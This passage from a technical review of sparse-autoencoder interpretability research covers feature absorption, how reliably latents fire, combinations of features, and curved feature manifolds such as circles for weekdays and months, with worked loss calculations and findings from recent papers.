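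The measure probably underestimates absorption because it misses partial absorption and cases in which several latents share the parent's direction. It also stops working after layer 17, because by then the model has copied the letter from the word's position to the position where it will answer. *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models* (2025) explains that Karvonen and colleagues later replaced the test of the model's answer with a direct measure of how much each latent adds along the probe's direction, which works at any layer. However, a latent can then count as absorbing even if the model never uses what it adds.

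Spelling may also be close to a worst case for absorption. A word always has the same first letter, so every latent for a single word is a perfect child of a first-letter latent. Concepts such as "flattery" and "manipulation" are more loosely linked, and the experiments on synthetic data suggest that absorption between them would be weaker and often partial. Even so, the strength of a partly absorbed latent is an unreliable measure of how much of the concept is present.

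### Do latents fire on the texts they seem to describe?

Researchers usually label a latent by reading the texts on which it fires most strongly. Those texts can't show where the latent should have fired but didn't. In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) devised a test for these misses that works for any latent and doesn't need a list of concepts chosen in advance.

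They collected 15 short passages that activate a latent and asked GPT-4.1-mini to write ten new passages with the same properties. The latent's sensitivity is the share of new passages that activate it. They never gave GPT-4.1-mini a description of the latent, because a bad description could make a good latent look unreliable.

To check whether the new passages resembled the old ones, human judges rated 62 passages that had failed to activate a latent and others that had succeeded, without knowing which were which. They called 79% of the failures "indistinguishable" from the latent's usual examples, compared with 83% of the passages that did activate it. Nearly all of the failures therefore seem to be due to the latents rather than the passages.

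Most latents with clear labels fired reliably on new passages, but some did not. Tian and colleagues found 1,347 latents with high interpretability scores in an SAE with about a million latents, trained on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. Of these, 82 fired on half or fewer of the new passages, including 23 that fired on a fifth or fewer.

Average sensitivity also fell as the dictionary got wider, from 0.92–0.94 in SAEs with 65,000 latents to 0.85–0.87 in those with a million, so the share of misses rose from about 7% to 14%. At a given width, sensitivity was higher when more latents could be active. The decline with width appeared in all seven SAE designs compared, including Matryoshka SAEs, which nest small dictionaries inside larger ones partly to prevent absorption.

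This decline suggests that the narrower latents in wider SAEs also fail more often to fire on text that fits them. We wouldn't expect finer distinctions alone to cause the decline. A latent for uppercase "L" is narrower than one for both cases, but its test passages would be limited to uppercase too, so it could still fire on all of them.

Absorption would explain these gaps, and it responds to width and sparsity in the same way. But the test doesn't show which latent fired in place of the silent one, so some of the misses may have other causes. For example, a latent may depend on a detail that its 15 examples share but neither GPT-4.1-mini nor the judges noticed. The averages also exclude latents that were too rare or that often failed to fire on shortened versions of their own examples. Tian and colleagues dropped 51% of the latents they sampled for these reasons at a width of 65,000, and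 79% at a million. The decline held when they changed the cutoff for shortened examples and when they corrected for how often latents fire, but nobody knows how the rarest latents would score.

### Combinations of independent concepts

Absorption depends on a child feature that rarely or never occurs without its parent, whereas Till's argument about combinations applies to features that are independent but common enough to occur together often.

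An SAE with three latents could represent three perpendicular features of strength 1, A, B and C, by learning one latent for each. If A and B are common and C is rare, it could instead learn "A without B", "B without A" and "A with B", and ignore C. With λ = 0.1, the latent for "A with B" lowers the loss by about 0.056 each time the two features occur together, and ignoring C raises it by about 0.90 each time C occurs. The second option therefore gives a lower loss if A and B occur together more than about 16 times as often as C occurs. Some features of ordinary text are thousands of times as common as others, so this condition is easy to meet.

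A wider SAE has room for C, but it may use the extra latents differently. If the strengths of A and B vary, the SAE can lower its sparsity penalty with separate latents for different mixtures (such as equal parts of both, or twice as much A as B), which would also look like splitting.

Toy experiments have produced such combinations, although the results are harder to interpret than they seem. In one design, each input contains one of two "x" features and one of two "y" features. A small model stores the x features in opposite directions along one axis and the y features in opposite directions along another. SAEs trained on its activations mostly learned the diagonal directions between these axes, which represent pairs such as x₁ with y₂, even when the strengths of the two features varied independently between 0 and 1.

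The L1 penalty causes this. If the two strengths are a and b, latents along the axes have a total activity of a + b, which averages 1. Latents along the diagonals have a total activity of √2 times the larger strength, which averages 0.94. Both dictionaries usually need two active latents, so an L0 penalty would not favor the diagonals. L1 favors them only because it is an imperfect substitute for L0.

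The SAEs' solutions were arguably valid, because every input contained a pair of features and nothing in the activations marked the axes as more real than the diagonals. The experimenters knew the "true" features only because they had built the data from them. In a fairer test, where 75% of inputs contained a single feature, more of the SAEs found the original features, but still not reliably.

Using latents for combinations of features doesn't always reduce the number of active latents. Suppose there are two groups of nine features, with three from each group active at a time. With one latent per feature, 6 of 18 latents are active, compared with 9 of 81 if there is one latent for each pair of features from different groups. Sparsity encourages combinations mainly when few features of each type are active at once. This is the case for words, since a token can't be both "the" and "of".

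### Is "the" in physics one feature or two?

The many latents for "the" in different subjects could be combinations of this kind, which the SAE makes from a compositional code. Or the model itself could have a feature for each pair of token and subject, which is the local code that Bricken and colleagues suspected.

A compositional code needs far fewer features than a local code. For 100 common words and 100 subjects, it needs 200 features instead of 10,000. It can also represent a pair that never appeared in training. As an Anthropic essay on distributed representations points out, it is easier to interpret too, because people can understand each part separately however many combinations there are.

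*Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2025) provides some direct evidence that models use such codes. Makelov and colleagues studied how GPT-2 small completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to". They described each sentence by three attributes: the name that completes it, the name that it repeats, and which of the two comes first. For each value of each attribute, such as "the answer is Mary", they averaged the activations over the sentences that had it and subtracted the overall average. Adding a sentence's three vectors to the overall average reconstructed its activations well enough for the model to do the task. When they tried a set of attributes that could in principle express more, the result approximated the same vectors.

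SAEs trained on these activations still tended to divide single concepts among many latents, so splitting can happen even where a simple sum describes the model well. However, the sentences all followed fixed templates, and a model may well process names in templates differently from "the" in a physics paper.

The main argument for a local code was that it allows sharper predictions than separate features, whose effects on the next token's score can only add up in a one-layer model. This argument is weaker than it looks for "the" in physics. Adding scores multiplies probabilities, so a feature for "the" that makes verbs thousands of times less likely would outweigh any boost a physics feature gives to physics verbs. Separate features fail only when the two together predict something that neither predicts alone.

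A better example is "die", which is an article in German and usually a verb in English. Very different words follow it in the two languages, so a dedicated feature for the German word would be useful. "The" means much the same in physics as in topology, so a separate feature for each subject would presumably be much less useful.

The location of the SAE also matters. Bricken and colleagues trained theirs on MLP neurons, which are well suited to detecting that several conditions hold at once, so they are a likely place for the model to compute combinations, if it computes them at all. An SAE trained on the residual stream could give different results.

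The latent for "the" in mathematics might be better described as "a mathematical noun phrase comes next". It fires most strongly on "the", but it also fires on "this" and "special" in mathematical prose, which also come before nouns. This description makes the latent seem less arbitrary, because it corresponds to something the model has to predict. But it doesn't settle the dispute, since the model could still be adding a feature for "a noun comes next" to one for mathematics.

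The latent's sparsity can't settle the question either, because a model need not use the sparsest code for its own activations. The test that Till proposed is informative for a one-layer model. If the latent's decoder direction is exactly the sum of a direction for "the" and one for mathematics, its effect on the next token is also the sum of their effects, so it can't make any prediction sharper than the two directions together would. A dedicated feature would have to be in whatever part of the direction remains after subtracting both.

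## Do language models represent some concepts as curves or surfaces?

So far, every feature has had one direction, and only its strength has varied between texts. That suits a concept like "this text is in French", but a day of the week also has a place in an order. Monday is next to Tuesday and Sunday and far from Thursday. A model could store this order by placing the seven days around a circle. With Monday at (1, 0) and equal steps of about 51 degrees, Tuesday is at (0.62, 0.78), Wednesday at (−0.22, 0.97) and Thursday at (−0.90, 0.43). The angle identifies the day, although neither coordinate is a concept that anyone would name.

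Such a circle would be a feature manifold, so there would be no single direction for an SAE to find.

### Position and strength

Two numbers describe the size of a manifold. The intrinsic dimension is how many coordinates it takes to locate a point on it, and the subspace dimension is the dimension of the smallest flat space that contains it. For a circle they are 1 and 2, and for the surface of a ball they are 2 and 3. A curve can wind through many more than two dimensions. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) found a curve in Claude 3.5 Haiku that tracks the number of characters in a line of text and occupies about six dimensions.

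Neither number includes the feature's strength. An activation can contain a little of "Monday" or a lot of it, so each point on the circle is one point on a ray from the origin. As the feature weakens, the circle shrinks towards the origin, tracing out a disc, or a cone if the circle's center lies away from the origin.

This may seem to contradict the linear representation hypothesis. Chris Olah, one of the researchers behind *Toy Models of Superposition*, argued in Anthropic's July 2024 update that it need not. The earlier paper had run together two claims, that features are one-dimensional and that they behave linearly, and Olah considers the second much deeper. It has two parts. A model combines features by adding their vectors, and it makes a feature stronger by lengthening its vector. A manifold can satisfy both if each direction in the earlier formula may depend on the feature's value:

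x = z₁a₁(t₁) + z₂a₂(t₂) + … + zₘaₘ(tₘ)

Here zᵢ is still the strength of feature i, and tᵢ is its value, such as the day of the week. For the feature "this text is in French", aᵢ is the same for every text, so the formula reduces to the original one. *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models* (Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley, 2025) uses essentially this definition.

Linearity still restricts the shape. A vector's length represents the feature's strength, so two different values can't lie on the same ray from the origin. If a model stored temperature as distance along one direction, 10 degrees would look the same as 20 degrees represented weakly. The subspaces of different features also need to be nearly at right angles, or the features would interfere when added.

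Many existing tools still work when a concept is represented as a curve or surface. For example, a probe can still detect Tuesday, because Tuesday is a single ray. But a circle contains infinitely many rays, and none of them is a better candidate for a feature than the others.

### When are two dimensions one feature?

Any two ordinary features span a plane, so finding a plane in a model's activations proves little. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, proposed a test for whether a multidimensional feature is just several smaller ones. They call it reducible if some rotation and shift of its coordinates divides them into two parts, a and b, in one of two ways:

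- The parts are statistically independent, so knowing a gives no information about b. Their example is the latitude and longitude of a place.
- The feature is a mixture, meaning that its values fall into two separate sets, one of which needs fewer dimensions. Their example is breeds of dog, if each breed has its own direction and only one is active at a time.

A feature that fails both conditions is irreducible. A circle fails the first because its coordinates depend on each other. If the first coordinate is −0.22, the second must be 0.97 or −0.97. Rotation doesn't remove this dependence, because rotating a circle leaves it unchanged. The circle fails the second condition because a straight line meets it in at most two points, so no substantial part of it fits into one dimension.

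Real activations are too noisy to meet such conditions exactly, so Engels and colleagues turned them into two scores. The separability index measures how much information one coordinate gives about the other, minimized over all rotations. The mixture index is the largest share of points that fits within a narrow band around a line. A good candidate for an irreducible feature has a high separability index and a low mixture index.

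These scores depend on which values occur together in text, not on how the model uses them. For example, a job applicant's age and years of experience always occur together and depend on each other, so they could count as one irreducible feature even if the model reads them separately. Engels and colleagues acknowledge that their definition is purely statistical, which is one reason they also ran interventions.

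### Circles for days and months

Engels and colleagues started their search for irreducible features with SAEs that others had trained on GPT-2 small and SAEs they had trained themselves on the open model Mistral 7B.

1. They grouped latents whose decoder directions had a high cosine similarity.
2. They reconstructed the activations from one group at a time, leaving out every other latent.
3. They plotted the results along their principal components, the directions in which the points vary most, and calculated the two scores.

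In GPT-2, three groups of features placed the days of the week, the months and the years of the twentieth century in order around circles. The researchers picked these groups out by eye, but they also scored high among the 1,000 groups, with the days ranking 9th, the years 15th and the months 28th. Mistral also had circles for days and months. The first principal component usually measured strength, and the circle appeared in the second and third, so the full shape was closer to a cone.

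The search found few other interpretable multidimensional features. Engels and colleagues could not tell whether such features are rare, have more than two dimensions, or are missed by this kind of grouping.

They next gave the models questions such as "Two days from Monday is" and "Four months from January is".

| Model | Correct on weekdays | Correct on months |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 31 of 49 | 125 of 144 |
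| Llama 3 8B | 29 of 49 | 143 of 144 |
| GPT-2 | 8 of 49 | 10 of 144 |

GPT-2 has the circles but does little better than guessing at this kind of arithmetic, so a model can have a circle without being able to use it this way.

For the two larger models, Engels and colleagues fitted a circle to the activations at the word for the day or month. They then moved an activation to another day's position on the circle and replaced the components outside the circle's plane with their averages across all the questions. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation with one from a question about the other day. Two coordinates therefore contained most of the information the model used to identify the day. Tests with positions inside and outside the circle suggested that Mistral identifies the day by the angle, as we would expect if length represents strength.

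At layer 8 of Mistral, the SAE's plane worked almost as well as the fitted one. Moving the activation in the SAE's plane put the new answer's score 2.01 above the old one's, compared with 2.58 in the fitted plane. When the researchers used the same two planes at layer 6, the SAE's plane still gave a gap of 2.32, but the fitted plane gave none. Grouping latents therefore seems to have found a plane that the model uses, rather than just a pattern that looks good when plotted.

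### Does the model calculate on the circle?

Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found in *Arithmetic in the Wild* that when Llama 3.1 8B is asked for the month six months after August, it adds 6 and 8 to get 14, then converts 14 to February. A more obvious method would be to move six steps around a circle of months, and small networks trained only on clock-like arithmetic do something similar.

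The researchers tested this by copying the part of the activation that holds the sum from one question to another. Copying it from "6+8=" into a question about months made the model answer "February" about as reliably as it normally answers such questions. Copying in the other direction made it complete an addition with 14, or sometimes 114. This worked in over 60% of cases and never produced a month. The model had combined the two inputs by layer 18, but they couldn't reliably find a circle for the answer until layers 22–25.

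The model stores the sum on separate circles with periods such as 5, 10 and 20. On the circle with period 10, for example, 14 is in the same place as 4. So the model does calculate with curved features, but not with the calendar circles. The month circle seems to hold the input and, later, the answer. This is consistent with the interventions by Engels and colleagues, which changed the input day and left the arithmetic to the model. Their evidence supports the claim that the model reads the circle as a feature, but not the stronger claim that the circle is the unit of the whole computation.

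### Ages, temperatures and colors

Days and months are unusual because they repeat. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) looked for a wider range of shapes in layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B. For each concept, they wrote a template sentence, filled in many values and plotted the activations along their principal components. Ages, temperatures and days lay along curves. Colors formed a bowl-shaped surface on which hue and lightness varied.

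Because only one thing changes in each template, this method will always show some arrangement of the values. The arrangement is informative because values near each other in the plot were also close in meaning.

Bhalla and colleagues then tested whether these positions affect what the model writes. They averaged the activations for each value to get its centroid and moved an activation from one centroid to another in small steps. As the activation moved from Wednesday to Thursday, the probabilities of the possible answers changed smoothly. The same happened when the model described a temperature in words or named a color from its hex code, the six-character code that web pages use.

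*Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues, 2026) compared straight routes between centroids at layer 28 of the same model with routes along a smooth curve fitted through all the centroids. Along the curve from Monday to Thursday, the model's answer changed to Tuesday and then Wednesday. Along straight lines, the probability jumped between days that aren't adjacent, and near the middle an unrelated word sometimes became more likely than any of the days. Across weekdays, months, letters and ages, the straight routes took the model's outputs about 2.8 times as far from their normal range as the curved ones.

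The same researchers also gave the model a long random walk through a 5 × 5 grid of arbitrary words, in which each word was followed by one of its neighbors. The activations formed a curved sheet. Moving across the sheet in one direction changed the predicted word's row but mostly not its column, and moving in the other direction changed the column but mostly not the row. The model can't have memorized this manifold in training, since the grid existed only in the prompt.

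### Why would a concept form a curve?

One explanation is that the shape comes from the statistics of text. Word embeddings provide the simplest case, because the dot product of two words' vectors roughly matches how much more often than chance the words occur together. Suppose this score is 1 for a season with itself, 0 for neighboring seasons and −1 for opposite ones. Then the vectors for the four seasons must form a square:

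spring (1, 0), summer (0, 1), autumn (−1, 0), winter (0, −1)

or a rotation of it. Nobody has to tell the model that the year is a cycle.

Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, prove a general version. If the score for two months depends only on how far apart they are, the embedding of month j consists of waves:

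(a₁ cos(2πj/12), a₁ sin(2πj/12), a₂ cos(4πj/12), a₂ sin(4πj/12), …)

The first pair of coordinates goes around once a year and the second pair twice. In real text, the scores fall roughly exponentially with distance, so a₁ is the largest amplitude and each later one is smaller. The months therefore form a circle with smaller ripples in other dimensions. Historical years don't wrap around, so the same reasoning gives an open curve with ripples. Both predictions closely matched embeddings trained on Wikipedia and the activations of a large language model.

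When Karkada and colleagues removed every co-occurrence between two months from the statistics, the embeddings still placed the months in a circle. Many other words are seasonal, such as "ski" and "beach", and a month's position can be worked out from how often it appears with them. Adding non-seasonal words such as "one" and "two" did not produce the circle.

*Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (2026) extends the same approach to other kinds of symmetry and explains why language models represent stars and other objects in the night sky as points on a sphere.

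The proofs apply to word embeddings, where each word has one fixed vector. In a language model, a word's activation also depends on context, which the theory doesn't cover. For example, "May" can be a month or a verb. When the prompt makes clear that it means the month, the arrangement of the months' activations becomes more circular from layer to layer.

Modell and colleagues offer a second explanation, that curves are useful. Each layer reads the activation largely through linear functions. If ages lay along a straight line, such a function could only rise or fall with age, so it could never pick out people of about 40. Suppose instead that the model stores both the age t and its square. Then

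80t − t² = 1600 − (t − 40)²

is a linear function of the two stored numbers, and it is highest at 40. The extra dimension bends the line into a curve and lets later layers pick out any age they need. This would explain why the subspace dimension is often larger than a concept seems to require. The two explanations are compatible, since the ripples that the statistics produce could serve the same purpose.

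The resulting shapes can differ from how people picture a concept. Modell and colleagues found that the years 1900–1999 lie along a curve in GPT-2 small in almost perfect order, but with unequal spacing. Distances along the curve have a 0.99 correlation with distances on a logarithmic scale of years before 2019, when GPT-2 came out. On that scale, 1998 and 1999 are nearly six times as far apart as 1900 and 1901. So the simple symmetry, in which only the interval between two years matters, can hold only roughly for this model.

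They also showed that the representations of days and months in Mistral, which look flat in two-dimensional plots, bend considerably in a third dimension. Representations described as circles are often circular only when projected onto two dimensions.

### Seven points or a circle?

There are only seven days in a week, so the "circle" could be seven separate points that researchers have joined up. Engels and colleagues agree that the days in their plots cluster at the corners of a heptagon, with nothing in between. The explanations for the shape don't require points in between either. The four seasons in the example above form a perfect square, and Modell and colleagues' theory predicts separate points for a feature with separate values.

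The test for irreducibility barely distinguishes seven separate points, one for each day, from an evenly filled circle. If the days are equally common and the band is as wide as the one Engels and colleagues used, seven exact points would have a mixture index of 0.29, because a line can pass through two of them. The circle would have an index of about 0.22.

Smooth steering is also weak evidence for a curve, because a language model's output probabilities are a continuous function of its activations. The probabilities would change smoothly even if we moved an activation from "Paris" to "banana", and nobody thinks that a manifold connects those two. Bhalla and colleagues' experiments show that moving between the centroids changes the answer in the expected direction, but not that the model ever uses the positions in between.

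The comparison between curved and straight routes has a similar problem. The fitted curve passes through the centroids for Tuesday and Wednesday, where we would expect the model to answer "Tuesday" and "Wednesday" whether or not the space between them means anything. The straight route's failure is also ambiguous. On a flat circle, the line from Monday to Thursday passes the angles for Tuesday and Wednesday in the right order, although the strength at its midpoint is only 22% of normal. A model that used only the angle would still output those days along the way. Jumping straight from one day to another is closer to what we would expect if each day had its own direction, or if the curve bent through several more dimensions.

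Wurgaft and colleagues also ran a somewhat better test, in which they specified a natural sequence of outputs and searched for activations that would produce it. The paths they found resembled the fitted curve more than a straight line. For weekdays, the R² was 0.77 for the curve and 0.42 for the line. But these paths too had to produce Tuesday and Wednesday, so we would expect them to pass near the centroids for those days.

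A better test is to look for text whose meaning lies between two days. In the July 2024 update, Olah suggested that a model placing "midnight on Tuesday" between Tuesday and Wednesday would be some evidence of a continuous feature. Engels and colleagues tried phrases like "very early on Monday" and "very late on Monday" in Mistral. Phrases with "very early" or "morning" shifted towards the previous day, and those with "very late" or "evening" shifted towards the next. Nobody had altered the activations, so the model itself uses at least some of the space between the days.

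Even this could be a mixture of two separate features, with a lot of "Monday" and a little "Tuesday". Such a mixture would lie on the straight line between the two points instead of on the circle. But halfway between neighboring days, the line is only 10% closer to the center than the circle is, and for months it is only about 3% closer, so the two are hard to distinguish in a plot of noisy activations. The measurements also come from layer 30 of 32, where the activation may partly reflect which day name the model predicts next.

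The objection is weaker for concepts with many values. Modell and colleagues found that all the dates of the year form a loop in one of OpenAI's text-embedding models, and that distances along the loop match the calendar with a correlation of 0.97. A curve describes 365 ordered points much more briefly than a list of separate directions does. Even for weekdays, seven independent features would be a poor description, because two coordinates carry most of the information the model uses.

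A model might also divide a continuous concept into pieces by itself. In Anthropic's May 2023 update, Olah and Josh Batson described a small network trained on features spaced evenly around a circle. Each input activated all the features within a certain angle of a random point, and they varied that angle to control how finely the network had to distinguish positions. They saw the network represent the circle in discrete units, which they named "emergent discretization" and thought might be what people mean by "features". They called the results extremely preliminary and suspected that the finest divisions came from a failure of training.

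Bhalla and colleagues describe the word "manifold" as "partly convention" and "partly hope". They use it to mean curved, low-dimensional structures that activations appear to lie on. Their working assumption is that these structures are smooth, as the strict mathematical definition requires.

Suppose an SAE has one latent for each weekday. If the model represents the days as seven points, the SAE can only split those latents further by the contexts in which the days occur, but if the days lie on a curve, it could also separate Monday morning from Monday evening.

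## Why does a sparse autoencoder cover one manifold with many latents?

No single direction can represent a circle of weekdays, so an SAE has to combine several latents. Bhalla and colleagues distinguish two ways of doing this. In capture, a small fixed group of latents spans the plane that contains the circle, and each day is a different mixture of those latents. In tiling, many latents point at different places on the circle, and each is active only near its own place.

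Tiling is a form of feature splitting. A tight limit on the number of active latents can make tiling unavoidable, and an L1 penalty favors it even when capture is possible. Whether a trained SAE tiles also depends on what its encoder can compute and how much the feature's strength varies.

### One active latent on a circle

Suppose an SAE has N latents spaced evenly around a circle of radius 1 and can use only one of them per input. If a point lies at an angle φ from the nearest decoder direction, the SAE gets the smallest error by activating that latent at cos φ, which leaves an error of sin φ. The error is largest halfway between two latents, where φ = π/N and the error is sin(π/N).

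| Latents | Arc per latent | Worst error | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 90° | 0.71 | 0.18 |
| 8 | 45° | 0.38 | 0.05 |
| 24 | 15° | 0.13 | 0.006 |

Doubling the number of latents roughly halves the worst error, so if the activations fill the circle rather than sit at seven points, a wider SAE can always reduce the error by splitting the circle further.

Now suppose the SAE can use two latents at once. Latents with directions (1, 0) and (0, 1) can produce every point on the circle if their activations can be negative. For example, Wednesday, at (−0.22, 0.97), is −0.22 times the first direction plus 0.97 times the second. An ordinary SAE's activations can't be negative, but adding latents for (−1, 0) and (0, −1) solves this. These four latents, with at most two active at a time, reconstruct the whole circle exactly, which 24 latents used one at a time can't do.

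The solution with four latents isn't necessarily easier to interpret. With seven or more latents around the circle, one could reasonably be labeled "Wednesday". In the four-latent solution, the latent for (0, 1) is active to different degrees on Tuesday, Wednesday and Thursday, and it makes sense only together with the other three.

### When a tight budget makes tiling unavoidable

Dalili and Mahdavi (2026), in *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*, extend this calculation to features of any dimension. Suppose a feature occupies a subspace of d dimensions and has strength t, and the SAE can use at most k latents to represent it. They define the covering number as the smallest number of directions that can bring every point of the feature within a distance ε of some combination of k or fewer of them. When k is smaller than d, they prove that

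covering number ≥ C × (t/ε)^((d − k)/k)

where C does not depend on ε. The proof compares the size of the feature with the size of the regions that the latents can reach:

1. Any k directions span a flat space of at most k dimensions. The points on the sphere of radius t that lie within ε of this space form a thin band, which covers a share of the sphere no larger than a constant times (ε/t)^(d − k).
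2. With N directions, there are at most kN^k ways to choose k or fewer of them, and each choice gives one band.
3. The bands together must cover the feature, so N^k × (ε/t)^(d − k) can't fall below some positive constant. Solving for N gives the bound.

For a circle with one active latent, the exponent is 1, which matches the table above. The exponent rises quickly with the feature's dimension and falls as more latents can be active. This table shows how much the bound grows each time we halve the allowed error.

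| Subspace dimension | One active latent | Two active latents | Three active latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 times | No growth | No growth |
| 3 | 4 times | 1.4 times | No growth |
| 6 | 32 times | 4 times | 2 times |

The growth stops once k reaches d, because d basis directions can reconstruct every point exactly. The definition allows negative strengths, so an SAE with only positive activations needs more than d latents (four for the circle), but the number still doesn't depend on ε.

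The bound gives a growth rate but no useful count, since C may be very small. It also requires the feature to fill at least a patch of the sphere in its subspace, and many manifolds in language models are much thinner. For example, the character-counting manifold in Claude 3.5 Haiku is a curve that occupies about six dimensions. With one active latent, the number of latents needed to cover a curve grows at most in proportion to t/ε, regardless of how many dimensions the curve occupies, so the 32 in the table would be far too high for this one.

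Noise and interference from other features weaken the bound further. Dalili and Mahdavi show that it still holds if we replace ε with ε + η + μst, where η is the size of the noise, s is the number of active features and μ measures how much their subspaces overlap. When these added terms are large, requiring a smaller reconstruction error barely raises the number of latents the theorem guarantees.

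They also studied temporal concepts in GPT-2, using 726 reconstructions from an existing SAE. These reconstructions varied mostly in about ten dimensions. They approximated each reconstruction with the best of N decoder directions from the same SAE, and the largest error fell slowly as N grew. This is consistent with the scaling in the bound, which implies that doubling N reduces the error by only about 7% when d = 10 and k = 1. But the approximation used one direction per reconstruction, while the SAE itself combines several, so the result illustrates the geometry more than it explains the SAE.

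### Does a real SAE have a tight budget?

SAEs for language models often have dozens of active latents per token, and a circle needs only two, so the bound doesn't force such an SAE to tile a circle. However, all the features on a token share those latents, so a feature with many dimensions may not get enough of them.

Dalili and Mahdavi tested this on synthetic activations. Each activation combined four of 256 features, which had between 1 and 16 dimensions. They trained TopK SAEs with 4,096 latents and counted how many latents accounted for 90% of the squared contributions within each feature's subspace.

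| Feature dimension | Latents per feature, 64 active | Latents per feature, 32 active |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 4 | 8.1 | 8.0 |
| 8 | 17.9 | 15.0 |
| 12 | 25.9 | 22.7 |
| 16 | 31.8 | 646.8 |

Sixty-four active latents are enough for four features, even if each has 16 dimensions. In that setting, the SAE used about two latents per dimension, as in the four-latent solution for the circle, where each axis needs one latent for each sign. With 32 active latents, the number of latents for a 16-dimensional feature rose to 647, but the SAE explained only 47% of the variation in those features' subspaces, down from 93%.

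The 12-dimensional features did not split, although dividing 32 latents equally among four features would give each only eight, so the SAE evidently doesn't divide its latents equally. All the features had the same average squared size, so each dimension of a 16-dimensional feature contained less of the variation. An active latent therefore recovers less variation from these features than from any others, which would explain why they were the first to have too few latents.

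This experiment supports the budget explanation better than the theorem alone does, because the SAEs had to learn both their encoders and their directions. It also suggests that a tight budget is unlikely to explain why weekdays or months split, because features with few dimensions kept their two latents per dimension at both budgets.

### Why L1 favors extra directions

Dalili and Mahdavi's second result applies even when there are enough active latents to form a basis. An example is the point (0.71, 0.71), which lies halfway between the axes on a circle of radius 1, with a penalty of λ = 0.1. Their loss halves the squared error, and they assume the SAE can choose the best possible activations for each input.

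| | Two basis latents | One diagonal latent |
|---|---|---|
| Activations | 0.61 and 0.61 | 0.90 |
| Half the squared error | 0.010 | 0.005 |
| L1 penalty | 0.121 | 0.090 |
| Total loss | 0.131 | 0.095 |

The diagonal latent reduces the loss by more than a quarter, although the two basis latents already span the plane. The same incentive favors a latent for A + B over separate latents for A and B, but there the combined latent represents two real features as one. On a circle, no pair of axes is more real than any other, so the incentive applies equally to every direction between them.

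The general proof starts from the shrinkage that L1 causes. With perpendicular basis latents, the best activation for each is its coordinate reduced by λ, as long as the coordinate is larger than λ. The reconstruction therefore misses by λ along every axis. If a new latent has coordinates c₁, …, c_d and the input has the same signs, its dot product with this error is

λ × (|c₁| + … + |c_d|)

Activating a latent lowers the loss when this dot product is greater than λ. The sum in brackets is 1 for a basis direction and more than 1 for any other unit vector in the subspace, so adding a latent for any new direction in the subspace lowers the loss on some inputs. On the remaining inputs, the SAE can leave the new latent off, which keeps the loss the same.

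Dalili and Mahdavi guarantee only a small improvement because their proof keeps the old activations fixed when the new latent turns on. For the diagonal point, the guaranteed reduction is about 0.0009, but the actual reduction is 0.036 because the best solution turns off the two basis latents.

They also consider an SAE that has a basis plus several exact copies of its directions. Rotating one copy by any amount toward the middle of the basis directions lowers the loss. So if the activations are always optimal, the loss favors spreading the duplicates out over the manifold.

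On a circle, the benefit of adding latents shrinks quickly. If the SAE reconstructs every point exactly with the smallest possible activations, their sum averages 1.27 with four latents, 1.05 with eight and 1.006 with 24. The sum cannot go below 1, the length of the vector, so going from four latents to eight achieves about four-fifths of the possible reduction. In eight dimensions, a basis with two latents per dimension has an average sum of 2.33. The sum can therefore fall much further, but it takes far more directions to come close to every point.

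The proof makes several assumptions:

- It considers one feature on its own, spread evenly over a complete sphere in its subspace.
- The SAE finds the best activations for every input separately, and they can be negative.
- The penalty is L1, and it is small enough compared with the feature's strength (λ < t/√d).

The result therefore doesn't cover TopK SAEs. It also compares dictionaries without following the training process, so it doesn't show that training would find the better one.

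But a penalty on L0 can also favor tiling. Suppose each active latent adds 0.1 to the loss, which also includes the full squared error. With two basis latents, the loss is 0.2 on most of the circle. With 24 latents used one at a time, it is 0.1 plus a squared error of at most 0.017. So the incentive to tile a circle doesn't come only from using L1 as a substitute for L0, unlike the incentive to learn diagonals in the toy model with two "x" and two "y" features.

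### What happens in training?

Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, trained SAEs on one synthetic manifold at a time, which shows what SAEs do with a manifold when no latents are needed for other features. The researchers first trained ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty on points from a circle of fixed radius.

SAEs with 4, 8 and 24 latents all spread their decoder directions around the circle. In the wider SAEs, each latent fired on a shorter arc. The loss fell only slightly as the SAEs got wider, but it kept falling until there were dozens of latents, which is roughly consistent with the calculation above.

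Higher-dimensional spheres could use far more latents, and the loss showed no sign of leveling off at 10,000. For spheres of six to eight dimensions, the loss fell roughly in proportion to N^(−0.05) between 100 and 10,000 latents, so ten times as many latents reduced it by about 11%. That reduction is small, but if the feature is common enough, it could still lower the SAE's overall loss more than learning a rare feature would.

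Michaud and colleagues then varied the strength by drawing points at distances between 0.5 and 2 from the origin, instead of placing them all at distance 1. The loss now leveled off at about two latents per dimension, or about four for a circle. They think the SAEs had learned a basis, with one latent for the positive direction and one for the negative direction along each axis. JumpReLU SAEs, which set an activation to zero unless it exceeds a learned threshold, also tiled spheres of fixed radius but stopped at about two latents per dimension when the strength varied.

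Features in language models vary in strength, including the circles that represent days of the week and months. Michaud and colleagues consider this probably the strongest argument against the worry that manifolds use up most of an SAE's latents.

Dalili and Mahdavi also trained SAEs on a circle, a sphere and a helix, each embedded in a 64-dimensional space with 5% noise. Their ReLU, TopK and BatchTopK SAEs, with 256 latents each, all tiled the shapes. (BatchTopK limits the average number of active latents across a batch of inputs.) The TopK and BatchTopK SAEs had four active latents per input, more than the two or three dimensions of the shapes, so the covering bound did not require them to tile. But the TopK constraint does not favor a basis over a tiling that reconstructs the shape equally well, because it limits only the number of latents active on each input.

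### Why varying strength matters

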